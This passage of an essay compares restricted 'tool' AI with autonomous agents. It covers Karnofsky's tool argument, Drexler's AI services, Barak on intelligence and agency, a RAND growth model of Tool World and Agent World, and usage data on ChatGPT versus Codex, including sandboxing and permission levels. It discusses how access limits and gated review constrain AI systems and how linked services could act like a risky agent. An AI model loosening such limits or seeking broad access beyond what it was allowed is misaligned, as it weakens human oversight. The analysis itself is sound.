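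1. It uses the data it has to calculate which action would maximise some quantity.
2. It reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

An agent does the same calculation as an AI that only reports its results, and then acts on it. Karnofsky argues that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software. If so, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report, without making the software less intelligent.

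Some critics objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could have a fixed set of safe ways to do this, such as using Google's search, and could otherwise explain what data it needed and why. People could drop a review step once it had proved unnecessary. This system has read-only access and gains autonomy over time, so it is less restricted than the tool in Gwern's essay.

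Separating calculation from action works best when one calculation leads to one action, such as paying the deposit on a warehouse. It is harder when each step depends on the result of the last, because the program can't finish calculating until somebody acts. Fixing a bug, for example, may take 20 rounds of editing and testing. A sandbox largely solves this, because the agent can do all 20 rounds there before it proposes a change.

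Karnofsky's argument is less useful on competition. Some critics said that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. In that reply, he didn't dispute that agents would outcompete restricted AI.

Karnofsky had thought that the distinction between tools and agents might give experts a good reason to be unconcerned about the risks of AI. He later came to doubt that they had a good reason, as he describes in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). This change concerned how dangerous AI is, and is little evidence about how useful tools are.

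### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited task, rather than a single general agent. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) presents the argument as a short chain of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can automate the development of more AI. Eventually there is a service for almost anything people want, including creating new services. No step requires an agent that rewrites itself or pursues its own goals.

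Drexler doesn't object to systems that act or learn from rewards, which Gwern recommends. In one of his examples, self-driving cars act on the road, but a central team collects experience from all of them, trains new software and tests it before release. With 100,000 cars, the team gathers experience 100,000 times as fast as a single car could, and can spread the cost of training across all of them. A car that learned independently, using only its own trips, would be worse and couldn't compete.

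Drexler also distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. When a situation calls for superhuman speed, the AI should respond by itself. Strategic choices can usually wait while people decide among excellent options that AI has prepared. Drexler calls the arguments that competition would force people to hand over strategic control "surprisingly weak".

This is the best reply to Gwern's economic argument, because customers still get finished work. But it supports gated access much more than text-only access, since a self-driving car that could only advise its driver, for example, would lose to one that drives itself.

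The reply also leaves open who combines the services. If launching a new bench requires a pricing service, an advertising service and a payment service, then whatever coordinates them can do everything they can do together. Unless each service keeps its own limits, the coordinator has close to broad access. Drexler warns that linked services could start to behave like a risky agent, and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals such as making money.

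Language models have weakened one part of Drexler's case. Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining specialised parts, but a single model can now translate, write code and interpret contracts. A company can still keep that model's access narrow by giving it different tools for each job.

### Barak on intelligence and agency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that intelligence and agency are separate. Developers used nearly all the computing behind a model like GPT-4 to train it to predict text, and very little to turn it into an assistant. Predicting text involves no action in the world, which makes it practical to train on an enormous scale. A model that had to act and wait for a result at every step could never get through trillions of steps. Barak compares the trained model to a forklift because it supplies the intelligence for whatever system someone builds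 around it.

If Barak is right, a system that loses its access to the outside world keeps most of its intelligence. The evidence for this is weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now put much more computing into training models by trial and error. The share of computing that goes to this training also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability depends on it, since a little practice can make a great deal of knowledge usable. But much of that practice can take place in a sandbox, so the newer training methods don't show that a model needs broad access to become intelligent.

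Barak concedes Gwern's economic point. Barak doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, and expects people to build AI that drives cars, writes code and makes trades.

### RAND's two economies

Sytsma estimated how much an economy would lose by having only tools. In both versions of the RAND model, output *Y* depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and labour. In Tool World, only humans count as labour:

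*Y* = *K*^0.35 · (*A* · *H*)^0.65

In Agent World, AI agents work too:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 · (*A* · (*H* + *ωN*))^0.65

*H* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents doing ordinary work, and *ω* is the number of humans each agent can replace, which ranges from one to ten.

Technology improves through research. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research on their own, and each does the work of one to 20 human researchers. Companies create more agents by buying more computers. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

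Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, growth is 3.8 percentage points a year higher with agents, and at the median it is 2.6 points higher. The 3.6-fold difference in the size of the two economies is an average raised by a few runs with explosive growth. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times larger than Tool World's. Tool World grew slightly faster in roughly 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them.

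Tool World's economy is only 3% larger than one with no AI, partly because tools in this model raise output only by speeding up research. The assistant that helped customer support staff resolve 14% more issues would add nothing directly to the model's output. If many office workers get gains like that, the model's estimate of what tools are worth is substantially too low.

The other main reason for the gap is that Tool World's population grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year, which limits both production and research. The assumed number of agents that a given amount of computing could support best predicted the size of the gap.

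The gap measures the value of autonomy and replication, since the model doesn't include the number of outside systems that agents can reach. The copies of Claude that built a compiler unattended, with no internet access, resemble the workers of Agent World. An AI that had every password in a company but needed an employee to trigger each step would be closer to Tool World.

The two economies also never trade or compete with each other, so the model doesn't show whether one would drive out the other.

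### What people use when they have both

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide their work between two OpenAI products, ChatGPT and the more autonomous Codex. The table covers the four weeks up to 11 June 2026. Output tokens are those the models generate.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |
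| Users in organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |

The two columns differ so much because people who use Codex generate far more text. At customer companies, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. Suppose one engineer in ten generates 90 million tokens in Codex while the other nine generate a million each in ChatGPT. Codex's share then averages 10% per engineer, but Codex accounts for 91% of all tokens.

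OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they have no usage limits, receive training, and work for the company that makes the product. In the legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, and then to about 75% within a month. OpenAI was promoting Codex internally at the time, so employees' choice to use it was not entirely free. Still, lawyers and recruiters seldom write software, which suggests that agents appeal to more than programmers.

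Tokens are a poor measure of value. An agent generates them while it plans, issues commands and corrects its mistakes, whereas a useful chat answer may be one sentence long. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but almost certainly did not do 50 times as much research. If a new version of Codex did the same work with half the tokens, its share of tokens would fall even though nobody had stopped using it.

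The size of the jobs people delegate is better evidence that they find Codex useful. In a sample of individual Codex users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those times from the requests, so the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the work.

Much of Codex's appeal may come from its autonomy. In one week, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at the same time, while about two-thirds of users in other organisations never ran more than one. Someone who has to answer questions after every step can't supervise five agents at once, regardless of what the agents can access.

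The split between Codex and ChatGPT also doesn't match the split between broad and text-only access. ChatGPT used at least one external tool in 21.9% of its turns, and Codex used none in about 40% of its turns. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with no network access, and on a user's own computer it can typically touch only the current workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. One allows only reading, another also allows writing inside the workspace, and the third removes the local sandbox restrictions. Users can loosen the defaults or connect services such as Google Drive, so the token shares mix several levels of access.

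Even OpenAI's staff, who have moved furthest towards agents, don't give them open-ended network access. OpenAI reports that Codex can complete common workflows under the company's internal network policy. The company could drop this policy, so it presumably thinks the restrictions prevent more trouble than they cause. The same staff now do almost none of their work through chat, measured in tokens. A company limited to chat would therefore probably be at a much greater disadvantage than one limited to gated agents, though part of the gap would come from the difference in autonomy.
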